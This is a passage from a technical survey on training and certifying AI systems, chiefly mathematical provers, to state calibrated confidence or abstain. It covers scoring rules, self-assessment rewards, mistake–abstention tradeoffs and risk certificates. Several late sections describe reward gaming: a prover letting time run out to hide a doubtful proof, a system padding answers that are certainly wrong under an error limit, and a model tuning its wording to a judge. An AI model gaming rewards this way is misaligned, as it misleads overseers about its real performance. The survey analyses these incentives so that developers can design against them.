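The last step is to average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 at the thresholds below c and the abstention reward at those above it:

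$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2$$

For a wrong answer, the first integral is −c and the total is −c². Damani and colleagues use these same rewards, so their formula amounts to training against every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

Tan and colleagues prove that unequal weightings of the thresholds also make honesty and full effort the best policy, provided that every threshold has some weight. They found that some weightings produced more overconfident models than others, so the choice still matters when training is imperfect.

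Wu and colleagues tested their model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
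| Qwen, averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 solved far more problems than the small model, but its stated confidence predicted less reliably which of its solutions were right. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because Wu and colleagues trained it to state its confidence in mathematical answers and only asked GPT-5 to do so.

For a long solution, it also helps to know which step is doubtful. In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step, and the lowest became its confidence in the whole solution. Only the final answer determined the reward. Even so, the ranking score for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right.

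### Rewarding a prover for admitting flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Its verifier is a language model trained to match experts' grades. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. A further check, meta-verification, assesses whether the faults named in a review are real, because the verifier could otherwise give the right grade while citing faults that don't exist.

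When Shao and colleagues asked their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1-|s'-s|)\cdot m$$

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the meta-verification score for its written assessment. The format term checks that the response contains both parts in the required form. If the format is right and m is 1, the rewards are:

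| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that submits a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if it admits the flaw and nothing if it claims success. It still has no reason to write bad proofs on purpose. Suppose it has a 2% chance of proving a theorem and will otherwise produce a fatally flawed proof. If it tries and grades itself 0, it earns an average of 0.02 × 0.76 + 0.98 × 0.24, or about 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 for a deliberate failure. If the proof and the assessment had equal weights, a real attempt graded 0 would earn the same as a deliberate failure.

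The verifier would presumably also give 0 to a response with no proof, so this reward still does not distinguish abstention from failure. It does distinguish admitted from unadmitted failure, which is arguably more useful to a reader, who can ignore a bad proof labelled as bad.

However, the generator's grade is not a probability. The reward uses the unsquared gap between that grade and the proof's actual grade, so a generator with a 30% chance of a perfect proof and a 70% chance of a worthless one earns the most on average by grading its proof 0. With a 60% chance of a perfect proof and a 40% chance of a worthless one, it should grade its proof 1, so a user who needs 90% certainty can't get it from that grade.

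The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. The system used a large amount of computing, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each one 64 times, and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not run a version without the self-assessment reward, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed to these scores.

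In a smaller but more informative experiment, the generator made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems from the Olympiad's 2024 shortlist, revising each proof in response to its own assessments. The proofs it graded highest scored well above the average attempt. Because the verifier did the scoring, this shows that the generator's self-assessments carried information at least about the scores the verifier would give.

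### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A low calibration error is not enough to make confidence useful. If a model is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. One method that Finlay and colleagues tested came close to this, with a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics and a ranking score of 0.51.

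In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw a milder form of the problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell, but the ranking score did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

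They trace this to the model's behavior before training. It stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and reinforcement learning can adjust only the statements the model produces. A model that almost never states 20% gets almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right, just as a model that almost never attempts a question gets little chance to learn that it should. Their remedy, a round of supervised training on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale, improved both calibration and ranking under all five reward methods they tried. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further and reads the confidence directly from the model's output probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a number.

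Training did improve the ranking score for Damani and colleagues, from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, and for Finlay and colleagues. They started from different models, so the reward may work well only when a model already uses a reasonable range of confidences.

Staying calibrated on a new subject is harder still. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's factual questions, and it answered 5.8% correctly. Training had lowered its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, which they describe as comparable to some leading models. But an error of 0.46 means that the model still gave roughly even odds of being right on questions it nearly always got wrong, so its stated confidence was still not trustworthy.

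### A right answer or an accepted proof

Training teaches a model to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the grader is the language-model judge that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones on MATH-500. The chance of acceptance is 0.3 × 0.838 + 0.7 × 0.336, or 49%, so a perfectly trained model would state 49%. It would state 34% even for an answer that was certainly wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors may affect confidence estimates in this way.

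The reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* can even penalize an honest self-assessment when the verifier makes a mistake. If the verifier gives full marks to a proof with a fatal flaw, a generator that claims the proof is correct earns 1, while one that grades it 0 earns 0.76. The generator starts as a copy of the verifier, so the two could easily miss the same flaws. Proof verifiers still make many mistakes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. The pipeline scores 82.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of accepted proofs that are valid with the share of valid proofs that are accepted.

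Lean largely avoids these errors, but it also makes some statements of confidence unnecessary, because running Lean on a finished formal proof is a better way to learn whether it passes than asking the model. Confidence is more useful before the attempt, when the system has to decide whether a theorem is worth the computing time. Finlay and colleagues show that this early confidence needs different training. They had models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They trained the first to match the share of right answers among all the responses to the question, and the second to match whether that answer was right. Swapping the two targets increased the calibration error of the final confidence on all three unfamiliar benchmarks for both models.

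Confidence also remains useful for what Lean does not check. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives the example of a problem asking for all real x with x² = 4. A prover can answer "the set of x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept the proof even though the answer merely repeats the question. A model could correctly be 100% confident that Lean will accept this and 0% confident that it has solved the problem. Training on whether Lean accepts the proof rewards only the first judgment.

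Predicting whether a verifier will accept a research-level proof is also hard. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence as they wrote. A panel of language-model judges accepted 10.8% of the proofs by GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the model's calibration error was 19.1 percentage points. The same model gets every final answer right on AIME 2026, a school competition with much easier problems, but a user who had learned to trust its confidence there would have little basis for trusting it on these proofs.

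Claude Opus 4.8 had calibration errors of only 1.7 to 2.5 points on the same theorems. The judges accepted about 2% of its proofs, so it could have had errors this low by stating 2% confidence every time. Yang and colleagues caution that the low errors don't show that the model can recognize its rare successes.

### Setting the threshold

Somebody still has to set the threshold for releasing answers by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. Training with a proper scoring rule has the advantage of postponing this judgment until someone knows how people will use the answers.

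The stated confidence also has to be accurate near the chosen threshold, which a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for one answer in 20 and is right on only 60% of those, while all its other answers have accurate confidences below 90%. Its calibration error is 0.05 × 0.35, or less than 0.02, which is lower than any Damani and colleagues report. But if it releases only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 40% of the answers it releases are wrong.

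## Separate limits and separate labels

A developer can set a limit on errors instead of a confidence threshold, and have the system abstain as rarely as it can within that limit. This keeps errors and abstentions as separate quantities, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many abstentions one error is worth.

### Learning with no mistakes allowed

The strictest limit on wrong answers is zero. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied a learner that must be reliable, meaning that it may say "I don't know" but may never give a wrong answer. It must also be useful, meaning that it rarely says "I don't know". The second requirement rules out a program that never answers, which would be perfectly reliable. A teacher breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches one per lesson. Because later lessons build on earlier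 ones, an undetected mistake could spoil everything that depends on it, as a bad lemma could in a ledger of proofs.

For some very simple concepts, no learner can be both reliable and useful. Suppose the concept is an upright rectangle, and the learner sees random points on a slanted line, each marked "inside" or "outside". If every point so far was outside, the true rectangle could still be a tiny one around the next point. So a learner that must never err has to say "I don't know" every time, however many examples it has seen. If errors are allowed, the learner can answer "outside" and will almost always be right.

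*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a version called KWIK learning, in which the questions can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. A run fails if the learner gives a single inaccurate answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a set level. There must also be an upper bound on how many times the learner says "I don't know", and each time it does, it is given the right answer.

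A simple method works for any finite set H of candidate rules, provided that one of them is true. The learner answers when all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees the answer and discards the candidates that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate, so the learner says it at most |H| − 1 times. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner can predict fights without error while saying "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for every group of patrons could have to say it 1,024 times.

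The guarantee is much weaker when there are many candidates. Suppose a rule gives the answer "yes" only if certain conditions, out of a list of 40, all hold. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

A theorem prover is worse off than a KWIK learner, because declining a theorem doesn't reveal whether the prover could have proved it. But Li and colleagues developed KWIK learning partly for exploration, where not knowing is a reason to try something. In one of their examples, an agent that guesses the cost of untried routes may take the same second-best route forever, while an agent that tracks which costs it doesn't know tries an unknown route and finds the best one. A prover could likewise use its record of "I don't know" answers to choose which theorems to attempt next.

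### The price of never erring

Allowing a learner even one mistake can greatly reduce how often it abstains. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the example of a million possible rules, each of which has the answer "yes" for a different single item. A learner that is allowed no mistakes may have to answer "I don't know" 999,999 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it can answer "no" until it is wrong, and the item it got wrong identifies the rule.

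Their general method for one mistake compares the size of the two camps among the remaining candidates. With a million candidates, the learner follows the majority if fewer than 1,000 disagree and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" before the first mistake removes at least 1,000 candidates, so there can be at most 1,000 of them. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 candidates, which the no-mistakes method can sort out with fewer than 1,000 further "I don't know"s. The total is at most 2,000, down from 999,999. With k mistakes allowed, the bound is

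$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

which gives 300 for two mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with a single egg has to go up one floor at a time, but someone with two can skip floors with the first.

The general method must track every candidate, which is impractical when there are exponentially many, so Sayedi and colleagues also give faster methods for particular kinds of rule. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs hard cases in which mistakes fall no faster than in inverse proportion to the abstentions allowed, so halving the mistakes may require doubling the abstentions.

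Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, ask the same question about a verifier that is still learning. The verifier reads a chain of reasoning and marks the first faulty step, if there is one, and an expert then gives the right answer. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it misses a faulty step and a completeness mistake when it flags a correct one.

If both kinds are allowed, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. A verifier that may never accept wrong reasoning has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would, and each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate. In the worst case it makes |H| − 1 mistakes. Between these extremes, the number of mistakes m satisfies

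$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{m}{i} \le |H|$$

where k is the number of soundness mistakes allowed. For a million candidate verifiers, this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Most of the difficulty of never erring therefore comes from ruling out the first error. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove the worst case, exactly one chain of reasoning is wrong and nobody knows which. A perfectly sound verifier must reject every chain it hasn't seen before, but a verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every chain until it makes that mistake.

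A verifier can also be perfectly sound while making few mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a sound verifier can start with an empty list of legal moves, accept only solutions made of moves on the list or given in the problem, and add a move whenever the expert corrects a wrong rejection. With 20 possible moves there are about a million possible sets of rules, but the verifier makes at most 20 mistakes. Perfect soundness leads to few mistakes here because the verifier can build up a list of what is allowed, but it leads to many when a fault could be hidden anywhere.

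These mistakes happen during learning, and an expert corrects each one. A false acceptance at that stage matters much less than one that reaches a user. Lean's kernel avoids the problem because its rules are fixed in advance rather than learned.

Balcan and colleagues then combine a learned verifier with a weak generator of reasoning. If the generator gets each step right half the time, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 steps in a row right. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator can try up to ten times per step, the chance rises to 98%. If all ten tries at a step fail, the system outputs "I don't know".

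For a learned verifier, Balcan and colleagues prove separate limits on the chance of releasing wrong reasoning and the chance of answering "I don't know". The first depends only on how well the verifier avoids soundness mistakes, while completeness mistakes add to the second. This supports keeping two error budgets, because a wrong rejection usually leads only to another try. The proof assumes that the set of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one and that, on most problems, the generator always has a reasonable chance of producing a correct next step. They did not test the method on a language model.

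Balcan and colleagues also show that a wrong rejection can lead to a false acceptance. A verifier trained only on a perfect verifier's decisions gets no training on what happens after a wrong rejection. In one constructed case, a wrong rejection makes the generator start proposing a hidden bad step, which the verifier then accepts. Training the verifier on the consequences of its own decisions greatly reduces these false acceptances, although it still makes wrong rejections. They note that a measure of total error would not show this improvement because it adds the two kinds of mistake together.

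### The risk–coverage curve

Once a system can rank its answers by confidence, a developer can see how many fewer questions it would answer at each level of caution. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong) at every possible confidence threshold. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve.

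Suppose a model answers ten questions. In order of confidence, its answers are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong. These are some points on its curve, with correct answers standing in for passes when calculating J:

| Answers released | Coverage | Selective risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 70% | 14% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 0.3 |

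J is lowest when the model releases every answer. It is the same in the first two rows, although the second row includes an additional error, and the curve shows that difference. The curve can also fall as coverage rises, as it does here between five and seven answers.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. This brings back some of the old problem, because a system that is excellent at low coverage and poor at high coverage can have the same area as one with the opposite pattern. *Knowing When Not to Answer* therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

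### Certifying a limit

A measured risk can be low by luck. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. To promise a limit, a developer needs an upper bound that allows for luck, calculated from answers that played no part in choosing the threshold. If m released answers contain no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

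Certifying a limit of 15% takes 19 answers without an error. A limit of 1.5% takes 199.

Such a guarantee needs a rule for systems that answer nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) defines the risk of a system with zero coverage as infinite, so a system that refuses every question can never earn a certificate. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) sets three separate limits for a system that can accept a verdict, appeal to a second verifier or abstain: a maximum share of accepted verdicts that do harm, a minimum coverage and a maximum number of appeals. Without the limit on appeals, the system could easily avoid the other two by appealing.

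Low limits are achievable with enough data. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) aims for a selective risk of at most 1.5%. Under the rule it selects most often, the system keeps checking an answer, releasing it once two checks agree with it or withholding it once three disagree. In five tests, each on answers from a generator left out of the calibration, the system released 79% to 81% of the answers, and 0.3% to 0.8% of those were wrong. On some other divisions of the data, only stricter rules were certified, so the system required all three checks to agree and released about 70% of the answers.

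A verification system from July 2026 makes its decisions auditable without using a proof assistant. It rewrites a solution as a series of small changes and requires a stated reason for each one, such as a calculation, a citation or a fact given in the problem. An unstated assumption then shows up as a change with no reason. On 185 expert-level problems, the system certified 105 solutions (57% coverage), of which 91.4% were right and about nine were wrong. With so few problems, the true precision could plausibly be from about 85% to 95%, so a user who can tolerate only 5% errors couldn't rely on the certificate.

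Language models that judged each solution as a whole were about as precise as the step-by-step method at the same coverage, but they failed on different problems. On 95 proofs containing planted errors, the step-by-step method caught 94.7%, while the models judging whole solutions caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions.

### COVCAL: when to trust a Lean proof

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, certify the use of Lean itself. In their system, COVCAL, a model first translates questions from ordinary language into Lean. Because the translation may fail or time may run out, COVCAL treats an unproved answer as unresolved rather than wrong.

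A language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 problems from MATH-500. The software grouped solutions with equivalent final answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and tried to prove the four most common answers in Lean. COVCAL then measured how many of the 32 solutions had an answer Lean could read, how many had an answer Lean proved, and how far the leading proved answer was ahead of the most common unproved answer. It released an answer only if all three measures were high enough.

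These checks matter because having a proof did not reliably mean that an answer was correct. The leading proved answer was correct 96% of the time when proved answers accounted for at least three quarters of the solutions, but only 20% of the time when they accounted for less than a quarter, although few problems in the latter group had a proof at all. Bourigault and colleagues also show that Lean's record alone can't certify a proved answer while a different answer remains unresolved, because the record is compatible with either being right.

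They aimed for a selective risk of at most 15%, with 95% confidence, and tested two ways of certifying it. The stricter rule compares 125 combinations of thresholds on 151 calibration problems. Because some combinations might look good by luck, the rule allows each only a 0.04% chance of a false certificate. Certifying a combination therefore requires at least 49 released answers, even if all of them are correct. With a general-purpose translation model of seven billion parameters, Lean proved an answer for 28% of the problems, or about 42 of 151, so the stricter rule abstained on all 20 random divisions of the data.

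The looser rule uses 76 separate problems to choose one combination, then tests only that combination on the 151 problems. It needs just 19 released answers if none is wrong, or 30 if one is wrong. It certified 12 of the 20 divisions, and COVCAL then released about 21% of the answers, of which 93% were right.

Using a translation model specialized for proving mattered much more than the choice of rule. With the eight-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2, Lean proved an answer for 79% of the problems, and the stricter rule certified 17 of the 20 divisions. COVCAL released about 48% of the answers, and 98% of those were right. With the 32-billion-parameter version, Lean proved an answer for 64% of the problems, and the stricter rule certified 13 divisions.

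Lean may have contributed little to this accuracy. In the run with the general-purpose translator, Bourigault and colleagues estimate from a manual check of 45 examples that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one "proof" showed only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The released answers were still mostly right, presumably because COVCAL also required most of the 32 solutions to agree with them. A simpler rule that ignored Lean and used only the model's confidence released 89% of the answers, and 97% of those were right. COVCAL is therefore good evidence that a developer can certify a partial signal honestly, but weaker evidence that this signal was worth using.

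### Separate labels in the reward

None of these certificates changes what a model learns. To do that, a developer has to put the distinctions into the reward.

*VeriLogic* does so for logic problems in which a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or is left open. The model has to write three lines of reasoning in every response, one arguing that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that it is unknown, and then choose between them. The first two must include a Lean proof. The local reward for each line r is

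$$R_r = \lambda_p R_{\text{path}} + \lambda_v R_{\text{ver}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term rewards a correct conclusion. The middle term rewards a valid Lean proof and is absent for "unknown", since there is nothing for Lean to check. The last term rewards consistency between the reasoning, the proof and the final answer.

The training software compares each line of reasoning only with the corresponding line of reasoning in the group's other responses, and applies the resulting advantage only to that part of the response. A broken disproof therefore doesn't lower the local reward for a sound explanation of why the matter is open. A further reward for the final answer applies to the whole response.

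*VeriLogic* reports average improvements over the best competing methods of 6.4% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5.0% for a Llama model and 1.8% for a larger Qwen model. These figures cover the whole system, which can also repair rejected proofs up to three times, so they don't show what the separate labels contributed. If no proof passes, the model falls back on its own judgment and can still answer "true", so this isn't a proof-or-abstain system.

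In Abstain-R1, the reward depends on whether an abstention is informative. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines x and asks for x² + y without saying what y is. A good response says that y is missing. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards, apart from a point for correct formatting:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
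|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" alone, or with the wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the missing information | −1 | 1 |

The extra 0.7 discourages a model from using "I don't know" as an all-purpose reply. When a model can't solve a question that may or may not be answerable, a bare "I don't know" is worth more than a guess only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 77%. If the model can identify exactly what is missing, that threshold drops to 50%.

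For answerable questions, though, this reward penalizes abstention more than J does. A model that correctly identifies a question as answerable but can't solve it loses a point by abstaining and nothing by making up an answer. The reward therefore trains a model to recognize incomplete questions, but not to recognize when it can't solve an answerable one. Liang and colleagues report that the trained model handled unanswerable questions much better than before training and about as well as some far larger models, while maintaining its performance on answerable ones.

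### A contest where "unknown" scores zero

Software verification offers a long-running example of separate labels. SV-COMP is an annual contest for programs that check whether other programs have a given property, such as never reading invalid memory. A contestant can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The 2026 contest evaluated 61 verifiers on C programs, using a set of 36,402 tasks. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, list the scores, which have been the same since 2021:

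| Verdict | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (the program has the property) | +2 | −32 |
| "False" (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | – |

The penalty for a wrong proof of correctness is twice that for a false alarm, but the reward for a correct "true" is also twice that for a correct "false". The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 16/17, or about 94%, for both verdicts.

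Suppose a contestant correctly answers "true" for 60 of 100 programs and guesses "true" for the other 40, with half the guesses right. If none of the tasks requires supporting evidence, the guesses improve J from 0.4 to 0.2 but lower the contest score from 120 to −480.

Most categories require evidence, called a witness, at least for reports of violations. A correct verdict earns no points unless an independent checker confirms its witness. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* also counts crashes, timeouts and running out of memory as "unknown", and Beyer, in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, lists "unknown" at zero points in the 2024 contest. So SV-COMP groups several kinds of unsuccessful attempt with abstention. It penalizes only wrong verdicts, which would mislead a user.

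The contest can penalize wrong verdicts because the organizers know the expected answer to each task. It also compares finished tools. Using the same scores to train a weak prover could lead it to answer "unknown" to nearly every task, as happened with some language models trained with heavy fixed penalties.

### The costs of separation

A developer who keeps more quantities separate has to choose more settings. *VeriLogic* has six reward weights, while J has none. A certificate needs a risk limit, a confidence level and preferably a minimum coverage, plus enough labeled questions to test whether the system meets them. It also applies only to questions like those in the calibration data, so a limit certified on school mathematics offers no guarantee on research problems.

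A limit on the average error rate can also permit bad answers. Suppose a system has 882 answers that are certain to be right, and its developer wants the highest coverage with at most 2% errors. The system can add 18 answers that are certain to be wrong and still meet the limit, with 18 errors in 900. Requiring each answer to be at least 98% likely to be right would exclude all 18. A minimum coverage requirement increases the incentive to add bad answers, because the system may need them to reach the minimum. Rewarding the number of correct answers instead of coverage removes the reason to add answers that are certain to be wrong, but the system could still use any room left under the error limit to add answers that are unlikely to be right.

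With separate labels, a learner can raise its score by moving results from one label to another. If a rejected proof loses a point and a timeout loses nothing, a prover with a doubtful proof does better to let the clock run out than to submit it. The failure rate would then fall without the proofs improving. Abstain-R1 has a similar weakness. A small language model judges whether an explanation names the right missing information, and training may favor whatever wording that model accepts. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for this reason and used a stronger one for the final evaluation.

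The label "unknown" is the hardest to check. A Lean proof of a statement confirms "true", and a proof of its negation confirms "false", but failing to find either proof doesn't confirm "unknown", however many attempts are made. *VeriLogic* and Abstain-R1 can reward "unknown" only because their training data labels the questions that have no answer.

In simple cases, a checker could confirm that "unknown" is the right answer. If all cats purr and Tom purrs, it doesn't follow that Tom is a cat, or that he isn't. A system can prove this by describing two situations that fit the premises, one where Tom is a cat and one where he is some other animal that purrs. A program can check both descriptions, so a developer could require such a pair before rewarding "unknown". For an open conjecture, finding the equivalent pair would be a major mathematical result.
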